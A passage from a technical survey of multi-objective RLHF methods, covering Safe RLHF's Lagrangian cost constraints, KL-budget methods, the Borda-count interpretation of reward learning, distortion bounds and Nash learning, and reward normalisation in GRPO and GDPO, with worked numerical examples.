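In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to language models. They trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness, then maximised expected helpfulness while keeping expected cost below a limit. Such a limit needs a cost scale with a meaningful zero, which comparisons between responses alone do not provide, so crowdworkers also marked each response as safe or unsafe. The cost model's training loss treats each mark as a comparison with an imaginary borderline response whose cost is 0, so unsafe responses should get positive costs and safe ones negative costs.

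Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0, but they limited the average cost instead because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce the stricter rule. With a limit on the average, safe responses can offset harmful ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of 9. They lowered the limit from 0 to −3 in the second and third rounds of training.

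The algorithm alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier:

ln λ ← ln λ + a · λ · (recent average cost − limit),

where a is a step size. The logarithm keeps λ positive, but the factor λ makes a small multiplier slow to react. With a = 0.04 and an average cost 1 above the limit, λ rises by 4% if it is 1 and by only 0.4% if it is 0.1.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the Safe RLHF problem with the full KL penalty subtracted from helpfulness, as in the formula above. The original implementation instead subtracts half the penalty from helpfulness, adds the other half to the cost, and divides the combined objective by 1 + λ. This gives weights of 1/(1 + λ) on helpfulness and λ/(1 + λ) on low cost, with a fixed KL penalty coefficient of β/2. The policy therefore solves the constrained problem for a penalty coefficient of (1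 + λ)β/2, which equals β only if λ ends at 1. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also take images, does the same.

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B and ran three rounds of training. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. The constraint was not the only cause of these gains, because each round also brought new comparisons, later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers, and each round used the latest model as its reference.

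A more direct test compared the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. With weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, training neglected one objective. Weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adaptive version, as judged by GPT-4. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier gives the same optimum if the penalty is unchanged. The gap must therefore come from how training proceeded, a difference in the effective penalty, or the coarse choice of weights.

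The practical advantage is that developers do not have to find that weight. *Faithful GRPO* (2026), a method for spatial reasoning about images, uses adaptive multipliers because fixed ones lead to a single point on the Pareto front and cannot enforce a threshold. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise gives each threshold its own multiplier.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. It replaces the limit on the average with one that must hold with high confidence. Another successor to Safe RLHF constrains the whole distribution of costs to address the problem of safe responses offsetting harmful ones.

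### Minimum levels without reward models

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies minimum levels directly to comparisons. Its method is called MOPO, an acronym Xiong and Singh also use for their target-set algorithm. A response's score on each objective is the probability that people prefer it to a response from the policy that generated the data. That policy scores 0.5 against itself, so a minimum of 0.6 has a clear meaning without any convention about constants. The solution is again a tilted policy, with these probabilities in place of rewards.

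Estimates from limited data may overstate how well a policy meets a minimum. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore apply the minimum to a pessimistic estimate of each constrained score, which is the lowest value an adversary could produce by reweighting the data within a KL budget. They then train the model to imitate responses in the dataset, weighting each one by its optimal probability divided by its reference probability.

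Developers rarely know which minimums are attainable, so at regular intervals the method resets each minimum to a fraction of the level an earlier policy reached, and makes that policy the new reference. This is a weaker guarantee than a fixed minimum. If the fraction is 0.9 and every stage only just meets its minimum, a level of 0.6 falls to 0.35 after five stages. The KL penalty also no longer limits the distance from the original model.

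With three objectives and the model Zephyr-7b-beta, the results were:

| Method | Helpful | Humorous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnihotri and colleagues | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| PARM, one reward model that takes the user's weights as input | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |

The method dominates MODPO but not PARM, which scores higher on harmlessness. When helpfulness and harmlessness are the only objectives, it beats PARM on Zephyr, (0.53, 0.51) to (0.45, 0.48), but does slightly worse on Mistral-7b, (0.45, 0.47) to (0.48, 0.47). Agnihotri and colleagues argue that existing weighted-sum methods miss large parts of the Pareto front. However, if policies can randomise freely, their solution is also optimal for a weighted sum with weights 1 and λ, so setting minimum levels reaches no points that a weighted sum can't.

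### Why the multipliers can oscillate

When an algorithm changes the policy and the multipliers a little at a time, each can overshoot in response to the other. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example with one prompt and two responses. One response scores 1 for helpfulness and −0.7 for safety, and the other scores 0 and 0.3. Average safety must be at least 0, so the policy can give the helpful response at most 30% of the time. The reference policy already gives it exactly 30% of the time, so the reference policy is optimal. The correct multiplier is 1, because it makes the weighted scores of the two responses equal.

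Suppose the policy gives the helpful response more than 30% of the time when training starts. The multiplier rises, and it has passed 1 by the time this rate falls to 30%, so the policy keeps moving towards the safe response. The multiplier then falls, but when it returns to 1 the rate is well below 30%, and the cycle continues in the other direction.

The KL penalty dampens these swings by pulling the policy back towards the reference, but it is too weak at β = 0.05 with the step sizes of 0.6 that Li and colleagues chose. If the policy and the multiplier update simultaneously, small errors grow by about 2% per step. Reducing the multiplier's step size below about 0.24 would make them shrink, so the instability is partly due to the choice of step size.

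The average over all steps can converge even when the latest policy keeps circling. That is enough for Xiong and Singh's algorithm, which returns a mixture of all its policies. But most developers deploy only the final model, so they need last-iterate convergence, which means that the latest policy itself approaches the solution.

Li and colleagues achieve this with optimistic updates, which anticipate the next step. In the version they tested on language models, they update the multiplier using 2g_t − g_{t−1} instead of g_t, where g_t is the current shortfall from the minimum. If the shortfall falls from 0.5 to 0.3 in one step, the update treats it as 0.1, so the multiplier rises more slowly before the policy reaches the minimum. The full method also predicts the next policy, and in the two-response example it shrinks small errors by about 6% per step.

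The latest policy and multipliers provably approach the solution at a geometric rate if Slater's condition holds, rewards are bounded and the reference gives every response some probability. For neural networks, under further assumptions, convergence is guaranteed only to a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on the approximation errors.

Li and colleagues ran their language-model experiment on Alpaca-7B, using the reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF*. Optimistic training met the safety constraint with competitive helpfulness, while ordinary training ended with worse safety. But they deliberately chose large step sizes to destabilise ordinary training. The policy's learning rate was about 5 times that in *Safe RLHF*, and the multiplier's step size was 12 to 50 times as large. The result is therefore evidence that optimistic training is more robust to poor settings, but it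 doesn't establish an advantage over a well-tuned baseline.

Developers can also avoid the oscillation by finding the multipliers before training. Since g(λ) depends only on the reference policy and the rewards, they can estimate it from samples of that policy, minimise it, and train once with the resulting weights. Li and colleagues object that this assumes training will reach the exact tilted policy. A network that only approximates it may violate the minimums.

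### A KL budget for each objective

Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, point out that attainable levels are often hard to know in advance. For example, an engineer may not know how much effort a robot's motors will need for a task. Their method, MO-MPO, instead gives each objective k a budget ε_k. Each training step has two parts:

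1. For each objective, find the policy q_k that raises the expected reward the most while keeping KL(q_k‖π_old) within ε_k, where π_old is the current policy.
2. Fit one new policy to all the proposals by minimising Σ KL(q_k‖π), with a separate limit on the total change from π_old.

Each proposal is a tilted version of the current policy,

q_k(y) ∝ π_old(y) exp(r_k(y)/η_k),

where the algorithm sets the temperature η_k so that the proposal uses its budget. (For an agent that takes many actions, the expected total of future rewards replaces r_k.) If the policy is unrestricted, the second part averages the proposals and mixes in some of the current policy.

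Suppose the current policy gives A, B and C probability 1/3 each, and the first reward has a KL budget of 0.01. The temperature is then about 2.93, and the proposal gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.396, 0.281 and 0.323. Multiplying the reward by 20 raises the temperature to 58.6 but leaves the proposal unchanged. Adding a constant to the reward also leaves the proposal unchanged, whereas every power mean is affected by at least one of these changes.

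For small budgets, η_k is approximately the standard deviation of reward k under the current policy divided by √(2ε_k). The update therefore resembles a small step on a weighted sum in which each reward's weight is √ε_k divided by its standard deviation, so quadrupling a budget doubles that objective's weight. With equal budgets, an objective on which all responses are nearly equal gets as much influence as one with large differences, even if the small differences are mostly noise.

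The KL penalty in RLHF discourages divergence from a fixed reference, whereas each of these budgets limits divergence from the current policy, which changes at every step. With a single objective and normally distributed rewards, updates that each used the full budget of 0.01 would bring the divergence from the starting policy to about 1 after ten steps and 4 after twenty. MO-MPO therefore needs an additional term if the final model has to stay near its reference.

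Abdolmaleki and colleagues first tested the method on a choice among three actions. When they multiplied one reward by 20, optimising a weighted sum led to that reward's best action even when its weight was only 0.1, while MO-MPO's policies did not change. In a game that trades treasure against time, MO-MPO found all ten points on the Pareto front and weighted sums found eight. But MO-MPO had about three times as many settings to try, and the researchers expect that weighted sums would also find all ten with better-chosen weights.

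The table compares hypervolumes on harder simulated tasks, where higher is better.

| Task | Weighted sums | MO-MPO |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid running, energy penalty as given | 5.0 million | 5.9 million |
| Humanoid running, energy penalty multiplied by 10 | 26 million | 69 million |
| Robot hand turning a dial | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Robot hand orienting a peg | 28,000 | 28,000 |

The advantage is largest where the rewards' scales differ most, as the theory predicts. On a fifth task, imitating recorded human movement, a variant of the method had a lower hypervolume (3.41 × 10⁻⁶) than weighted sums (3.86 × 10⁻⁶). None of these experiments involved language models.

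### From budgets back to weights

KL budgets are an unintuitive way to express how important each objective is. In *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues replace unequal budgets with weights in the fitting step. Their new method, DiME, minimises Σ α_k KL(q_k‖π), so an unrestricted policy becomes the weighted average of the proposals q_k. When budgets are small and the rewards vary equally, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 with equal budgets give the first objective four times the influence of the second, whereas budgets in the same ratio would give it only twice the influence. DiME also works with improvement methods that cannot meet a budget exactly, but it is unaffected by reward scale only if the temperatures are still set using KL budgets.

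The 2021 paper also treats closeness to a fixed policy π_b as an objective, with ln(π_b/π_old) as its reward. In one application, an existing policy guides a new agent. The weight on imitating that policy rises while the agent's expected return is below a threshold and falls when it is above, much like a Lagrange multiplier. On five simulated tasks, agents trained this way achieved higher final returns than pure imitation and learned much faster than agents that started from scratch. The researchers set the threshold from the return that pure imitation achieved, so even here they needed some information about attainable levels.

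### What a designer must know in advance

| | Minimum levels | KL budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Developers choose | One reward to maximise and a level for each of the others | A budget for each objective |
| They need to know | Which levels are acceptable and attainable | How important the objectives are relative to one another |
| If a reward's unit or zero changes | They must convert its level, and rescaling the main reward also requires a new β | Nothing needs to change |
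| What they control | The lowest acceptable average rewards | The pull of each objective at each step |

When setting minimum levels for a language model, developers can start from the reference policy's average rewards, which they can measure before training. They might require, for example, that harmlessness not fall below the reference's average while helpfulness improves. The reference meets that requirement, so the problem always has a solution. KL budgets are easier to set when nobody can interpret the reward scales, but they do not guarantee a particular level of harmlessness, and developers learn the final trade-off only by training the model.

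## When the rewards come from people's comparisons: the voting rules inside RLHF

All the methods so far, including minimum levels and KL budgets, take the reward functions as given. But when people disagree, a reward fitted to their comparisons already contains a compromise. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions as implicit rules for aggregating preferences, even where designers mean to stay neutral. We can identify the rule using social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions. For the usual Bradley–Terry fit, it is the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

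### Reward learning as a Borda count

The rule bears the name of the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative:

Borda(y) = E_z[P(y beats z)].

Here P(y beats z) is the share of people who prefer y to z, and z is drawn from the distribution developers use to sample responses for comparison. Comparing a response with itself counts as a tie, so P(y beats y) = 1/2.

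Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that reward learning ranks responses by this score. Suppose that comparisons are unlimited and that the reward model can give each response to a prompt any number it likes. Training then minimises

−E_{y,z}[ P(y beats z) ln σ(r(y) − r(z)) ].

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each r(y) is zero, which gives

E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = Borda(y).

The left-hand side is f(r(y)), where f(t) = E_z[σ(t − r(z))]. Because f is strictly increasing and the same for every response, one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The identity goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 method for ranking tournament players.

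Training with a KL penalty gives the tilted policy π*(y)/π_ref(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z, so the ratio of new to old probabilities ranks responses in the same order as their Borda scores. A response with a low score can still be the most likely one if the reference strongly favours it.

Suppose 60% of people rank three responses in the order X, Y, Z and 40% rank them Y, Z, X, and each person always chooses according to their ranking. The last column assumes that the reference gives each response probability 1/3 and that β = 0.1.

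| Response | Preferred to X by | Preferred to Y by | Preferred to Z by | Borda score | Fitted reward | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 0.567 | 0 | 0.045 |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 0.633 | 0.305 | 0.955 |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 0.300 | −1.24 | 0.000 |

A majority prefers X to each of the others, but Y gets the highest reward because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% rank X last. A small β then turns a modest lead in reward into odds of 21 to 1 in Y's favour. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda's rule favours broadly acceptable responses over those with narrow majority support, though the classic objection is that it favours bland ones.

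Many developers replace the individual labels for each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the reward, and this can reverse the result. It leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, and X wins both of its contests.

### Near-duplicate responses

Borda scores depend on which alternatives are in the comparison set. This is a practical problem because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Suppose the set contains four nearly identical versions of Y instead of one. Nobody's preferences have changed, but X now has four opponents that it beats 60% of the time, while each version of Y is mostly compared with copies of itself, which it ties. The Borda score of X is now 0.583, and that of each version of Y is 0.567. With one version of Y, training at β = 0.1 multiplied the odds of Y over X by 21. With four, it roughly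 halves the odds of each version over X. Extra versions of Z would instead increase Y's lead.

Three contributors to Halpern and colleagues' survey developed a correction that weights each response by the share of the response space that lies closest to it. The four versions of Y then split the weight that a single version would have, which restores the original ranking. Their proof assumes that similar responses fare similarly in comparisons and adds a small penalty on large rewards. Someone still has to choose the numerical representation of text and the distance measure that determine which responses count as similar.

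### Overruling a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers one response to another and each person's ranking is consistent, the preferred response has a higher Borda score. An unrestricted reward model therefore respects unanimity. Real reward models score all responses with the same parameters, and this can break the guarantee.

In one example, the reward is a weighted sum of two features, detail and warmth. For 40% of people, utility equals detail minus warmth. For the other 60%, it equals three times warmth minus detail. Each person chooses the response that gives them the higher utility.

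- When two responses differ only by one unit of detail, 40% prefer the more detailed one. The fitted weight on detail is ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405.
- When they differ only by one unit of warmth, 60% prefer the warmer one. The fitted weight on warmth is +0.405.

Suppose one response has two more units of detail and one more unit of warmth than another. It is better by 1 for both the first group (2 − 1) and the second (3 − 2), so everyone prefers it. But the fitted reward scores it 0.405 lower (2 × 0.405 − 0.405). Including this pair in the training data corrects the error only if there are at least about 4 comparisons of it for every 100 on each of the other two pairs.

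*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that such reversals can occur with the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of alternatives, even when the reward model is trained on every annotator's choice on every pair of responses. Training minimises the loss over all comparisons together, so it can reverse a unanimous preference to better fit comparisons that affect the loss more.

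Their theorem covers linear rewards on fixed features, but developers often train the features too. According to Halpern and colleagues, the later *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) extends the failure to richer reward models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a method for fitting linear rewards that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than Bradley–Terry fitting.

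### What comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons do not determine which response has the highest average utility, a more basic problem that better fitting cannot solve. In the example with X, Y and Z, suppose each person's first choice is worth 1 to them, their second 0.5 and their last 0. Y then has an average utility of 0.7 and X has 0.6. If the majority instead values Y at 0.1, every comparison stays the same, but Y's average falls to 0.46, below X's.

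Under the Bradley–Terry model, people who care more about a difference choose more consistently, so with enough answers from one person, a developer could recover that person's utilities, up to a constant. Pooled answers from many people do not allow this, because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of users value a response at 1 more than the alternative, and 30% value it at 10 less. The share who choose it is 0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−10), or 51.2%, so it gets the higher reward although its average utility is 2.3 lower. If the minority's loss were 100 instead of 10, the average would be 29.3 lower, but the share would barely change.

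They also show that when differences in features follow a normal distribution, the fitted reward points in the direction of a weighted average of individual utilities, where each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. People with the strongest preferences get the least weight because their choices vary least. The variance is 0.20 for someone who picks one response 73% of the time and 0.01 for someone who picks it 99% of the time.

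Aouad and colleagues propose a remedy for populations whose disagreement is symmetric around the average. In such populations, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility, so they train the reward to predict only which response wins, not the margin. In tests with simulated people modelled on real ones, this reduced disagreement with the population's true average preferences from 12% of comparisons to 8%, even though the tests did not impose symmetry. The remedy would not help in the 70–30 example, where the disagreement is far from symmetric.

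### One comparison per person or two

Welfare functions that reward balance need even more information than the average does. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two responses produces the same 50–50 result as one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences.

Asking each person the same question twice can separate these populations, provided the noise in the two answers is independent. Indifferent people repeat their answer half the time, while people who choose their preferred response 95% of the time repeat it 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). The developer must know which two answers came from the same person, so the test fails if labels are pooled anonymously.

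Halpern and colleagues report general results of this kind for utilities that are linear in known features. Whether people follow the Bradley–Terry model or always choose the response they value more, two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of preferences under mild structural conditions. Knowing that distribution is enough to optimise any welfare function. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can also help, as can recording how long they take to answer. These results concern what is possible in principle, and estimating the distribution may still take a lot of data.

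### How much average utility can be lost

Even if developers cannot identify the best response, they may be able to find one that is nearly as good. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a method falls short by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best attainable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person prefers y to z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))). The parameter η, which they call β, measures how reliably choices follow utilities and is unrelated to the KL penalty.

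They prove that if each person supplies one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

even with unlimited people. To see why, take η = 4.6, so that people choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 with 99% probability. Suppose 2.3% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and all others at 0.01. Every comparison then comes out 50–50, so no rule can do better than guess which response is special. Its average utility is 0.023, compared with 0.0098 for the others, a ratio of 2.34.

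Without a KL penalty, reward learning puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda score. Its distortion is at least about η when η is large, and at most the square of the expression above, or about η²/4.

| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper bound for reward learning without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
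| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

Limiting the KL divergence can make distortion far worse, so that it grows exponentially in η. The example behind this result has a popular response, a mild one and a niche one. Let η = 10, and suppose 99.98% of people value them at 1, 0.1 and 0, while the other 0.02% value only the niche response, at 1. Both the mild and the niche response nearly always lose to the popular one, but the niche response wins slightly more often (0.0245% of the time, compared with 0.0223%). If almost all comparisons involve the popular response, the niche response therefore gets a higher reward than the mild one. If the reference policy also almost never gives the popular response, the KL limit leaves a choice between the other two. Training then picks the niche response, with an average utility of 0.0002 instead of 0.1.

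### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A direct comparison would have avoided this mistake, since 73% of people would choose the mild response over the niche one. Some methods therefore skip the reward and use the comparisons directly. But majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose 40% of people rank three responses a, b, c, another 35% rank them b, c, a, and 25% rank them c, a, b. Then 65% prefer a to b, 75% prefer b to c and 60% prefer c to a, so whichever response a developer picks, a majority prefers another one.

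A maximal lottery instead picks a response at random, using a probability distribution that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other distribution. In the cycle, the maximal lottery gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If one response beats every other by a majority, it gets all the probability, so in the earlier example the maximal lottery always picks X.

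Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced, applies the idea to language models. Two policies play a game in which each tries to produce the response that people prefer, and training looks for the equilibrium, usually by having a policy play against its own earlier versions. With a KL penalty, the first player's payoff is

P(π beats π′) − β KL(π‖π_ref) + β KL(π′‖π_ref).

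Against a fixed opponent π′, this is ordinary KL-regularised training with a single reward, the probability of beating π′. The best reply is therefore a tilted policy. At the equilibrium the policy is the best reply to itself:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( P(y beats π*) / β ).

In the example with X, Y and Z, the equilibrium at β = 0.1 gives them probabilities of 0.64, 0.31 and 0.05. The penalty is effectively stronger here than in reward learning at the same β, because a probability of winning cannot exceed 1, whereas a fitted reward has no upper limit.

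Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any rule can guarantee. The proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(η(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ η(L u − ℓ v),

where L = 1/4 is the curve's slope at zero and ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η is its average slope between 0 and η. Let π_N be the Nash policy and let π° be the allowed policy with the highest average utility U. Since π_N wins at least half its comparisons against π°, averaging the inequality over people and responses gives

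0 ≤ L U(π_N) − ℓ U(π°).

The ratio U(π°)/U(π_N) is therefore at most L/ℓ, which is exactly the lower bound for any rule.

The same bound holds with a KL penalty, but only against policies whose KL divergence from the reference is no larger than that of π_N. At the equilibrium, no opponent beats π_N after both KL penalties are counted, so an opponent whose penalty is no larger must lose at least half the comparisons. The bound doesn't show whether β was well chosen. The reference policy would satisfy it trivially, because no other policy has zero KL divergence from the reference.

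The guarantee also applies only to the average over the whole population, so a subgroup can do much worse. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends it to every group in a list at once, using a policy that takes a user's group memberships as input. Overlapping groups make this hard, because a user who belongs to several groups still receives only one policy. The amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

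Regularisation also makes the equilibrium easier to learn. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, prove for one model of cyclic preferences that the policy's shortfall is at most proportional to the square of the error in the estimated preferences. The result holds for a broad class of penalties, including KL.

### Reasons to keep scalar rewards

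Worst-case ratios can make reward learning look worse than it is. In the example behind the lower bound, a ratio of 2.34 corresponds to a loss of only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio also depends on where the zero of utility lies, which comparisons do not determine. If every utility in that example were higher by 1, the ratio would be 1.01.

The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy, which developers can reduce by collecting comparisons of the reference policy's own responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how well reward learning does when the two distributions match. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues examine the mismatch in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* and analyse training with clipped rewards. Haghtalab worked on both papers. In the title of the later one, she and her co-authors call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

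In ordinary cases, developers may want Borda's tendency to favour compromises. In the example, if second choices are worth 0.5, reward learning picks Y, which has the higher average utility, while the maximal lottery picks X, which 40% of people rank last. Nash learning has the better guarantee, but it is not better for every population.

Developers can also recombine separate rewards for people or groups later. An equilibrium between policies has already combined their preferences, so giving one group more influence means solving the game again.

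Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study the case where individual utilities are known. They assume that these utilities are linear in a shared set of features and that the model chooses between pairs of options. A single vector then summarises the model's effect on everyone, and each person's welfare is a weighted sum of its entries. The attainable vectors form a convex set, so maximising average welfare is a linear problem, and limits on the harm to any person or group become additional constraints. In the example with detail and warmth, averaging the utilities gives weights of −0.2 and 1.4, so the response that everyone prefers correctly scores higher, by 1. This approach requires estimates of each person's utilities in units that are comparable between people.

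### Agents that learn from one another

The training setup can also affect whether the size of a reward matters. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, studies agents that each have their own preference data and can observe one another's policies. One application is training across institutions that cannot pool their data. In every round, each agent takes a KL-regularised step that penalises moving away from a reference distribution and judges the agent's responses against those from an opponent distribution. Each of these distributions can be fixed or can be an average of the policies the agent observes.

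His example has three agents with the same β and three responses, y₀, y₁ and y₂. The central agent's rewards for these responses are 6, 0 and 0.3, and each outer agent's rewards are 0, 1 and 0.5. Each outer agent gives 20% of its attention to the central agent, which divides 60% of its own attention between the two outer agents. An agent's influence is its long-run share of attention, with attention from influential agents counting for more. The central agent's influence is 1/4, and each outer agent's is 3/8.

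| Reference | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Each agent reaches its own tilted policy |
| Average of observed policies | Fixed | All three settle on y₀ |
| Fixed | Average of observed policies | The agents keep different mixtures |
| Average of observed policies | Average of observed policies | All three settle on y₁ |

The reference determines whether the agents reach a common policy, and the opponent determines whether the size of their rewards matters. With a fixed opponent, rewards count in full. The centre contributes 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 in favour of y₀, which outweighs the others' 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for y₁, so y₀ wins. When the opponent is an average of current policies, only the probability of winning a comparison counts. The centre prefers y₀ to y₁ with near certainty, about 0.5 above an even chance, so it contributes 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 for y₀. The others prefer y₁ with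 a probability of 0.73, or 0.23 above an even chance, so they contribute 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17 for y₁, and y₁ wins.

When the reference is an average, an agent's weight is its influence divided by its β. If the centre's β were three times as large as the others', its contribution in the case with a fixed opponent would fall from 1.5 to 0.5, and all three agents would settle on y₁. Products of policies trained with different penalties follow the same rule, because the averaged reference is itself a weighted product of the agents' policies. In a small experiment, three language models trained on different attributes of a human-rated dataset settled on the response that the rule predicts, both when one model's extra weight came from a lower β and when it came from receiving more attention.

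An agent with a faulty or manipulated reward therefore affects the result in proportion to its influence, so a single well-placed agent can decide the outcome in a network of any size. An agent that never updates can also have a large effect. Suppose the central agent is a frozen model that the other two learn from, and both the reference and the opponent are averages. Each of the other two then ends up giving y₀ 71% of the time and y₁, its own favourite, only 26%.

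## From reward vector to gradient: how training algorithms change the weights

Whichever way developers combine their rewards, a training algorithm must use the result to update the model's parameters, and this step can change both the weights on the rewards and the strength of the KL penalty. Some versions of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and many developers now use, change both.

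### One advantage from several rewards

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses from the current policy and scores them. With several rewards, developers usually add them up first, using weights α_k. The advantage of response j is then

A_j = (r_j − group mean) / group standard deviation,

where r_j is its total reward. Each update raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. The KL penalty is a separate term with a fixed β.

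Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, work through the smallest case, with two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the total rewards are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.707, so the advantages are −0.707 and 0.707. If the totals are 0 and 2, the gap is twice as large, but so is the standard deviation, and the advantages stay the same. Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward before adding:

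A_j = Σ_k α_k (r_{k,j} − mean_k) / std_k.

When the totals are 0 and 2, the second response is better on both rewards, so its advantage is 0.707 + 0.707 = 1.414. When the totals are 0 and 1, its advantage is still 0.707. GDPO then normalises these sums across the batch of prompts so that updates do not grow with the number of rewards. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed normalising each reward separately, without the batch step.

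Compared with the intended objective, GRPO loses the size of reward differences on one prompt relative to those on another. Liu and colleagues also see the problem with GRPO as lost information, but their reason is that different combinations of rewards lead to the same advantages. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, a method for training models to caption images, prove that an algorithm that sums the rewards first cannot distinguish responses with equal totals. But a weighted sum treats such responses alike by design, and so does its tilted policy.

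Normalising each reward separately can also fail to tell responses apart. If three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second, the second reward is one minus the first. With equal weights, the two normalised rewards therefore cancel exactly, and every advantage is zero. Liu and colleagues give this example but say that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages.

### Deriving the effective weights and penalty

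The effect of normalisation on the objective is easiest to derive for a very large group, ignoring GRPO's cap on the size of each update (clipping). Let σ(x) be the standard deviation of the total reward on prompt x under the current policy. Holding σ(x) fixed during an update, GRPO maximises

E_π[r]/σ(x) − β KL(π‖π_ref).

Multiplying by σ(x) does not change which policy is best, and gives

E_π[r] − β σ(x) KL(π‖π_ref).

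The effective strength of the penalty is therefore βσ(x), as Vojnovic and Yun also point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025). For a right-or-wrong reward, σ(x) is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. At β = 0.1, the effective strength is 0.05 on a prompt the model solves half the time and about 0.01 on one it solves 1% of the time. The effective strength also falls during training as the policy settles on one response.

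In GDPO, each reward has its own standard deviation σ_k(x), so the same reasoning gives reward k a weight of α_k/σ_k(x). The table compares the methods, where s is the standard deviation GDPO computes across the batch.

| Method | Weight on reward k | Effective KL strength |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean only | α_k | β |
| GRPO | α_k | βσ(x) |
| GDPO | α_k/σ_k(x) | βs |

GDPO's relative weights therefore differ from prompt to prompt. Every point on the Pareto front for average rewards corresponds to one set of weights for all prompts, so GDPO can move the policy off that front. Suppose two prompts are equally common, each has two responses, and the reference policy gives every response a probability of 0.5. The responses score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the first prompt, and (1, 0) and (0, 0.1) on the second. With equal weights, the normalised rewards cancel on both prompts, so training leaves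 the policy at the reference, with average rewards of (0.5, 0.275).

A better policy gives the second response a probability of 0.55 on the first prompt and the first response a probability of 0.6 on the second prompt. Its average rewards are (0.525, 0.295), and at β = 0.1 the average penalty is only 0.001. The policy loses some of one reward, such as harmlessness, on the prompt where there is little to gain and recovers it on the prompt where there is more. A developer might still prefer GDPO's result if reward sizes are not comparable between prompts.

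### What GRPO's KL term does

Vojnovic and Yun also examine how GRPO estimates the KL divergence. For each sampled response, it computes

π_ref/π − ln(π_ref/π) − 1.

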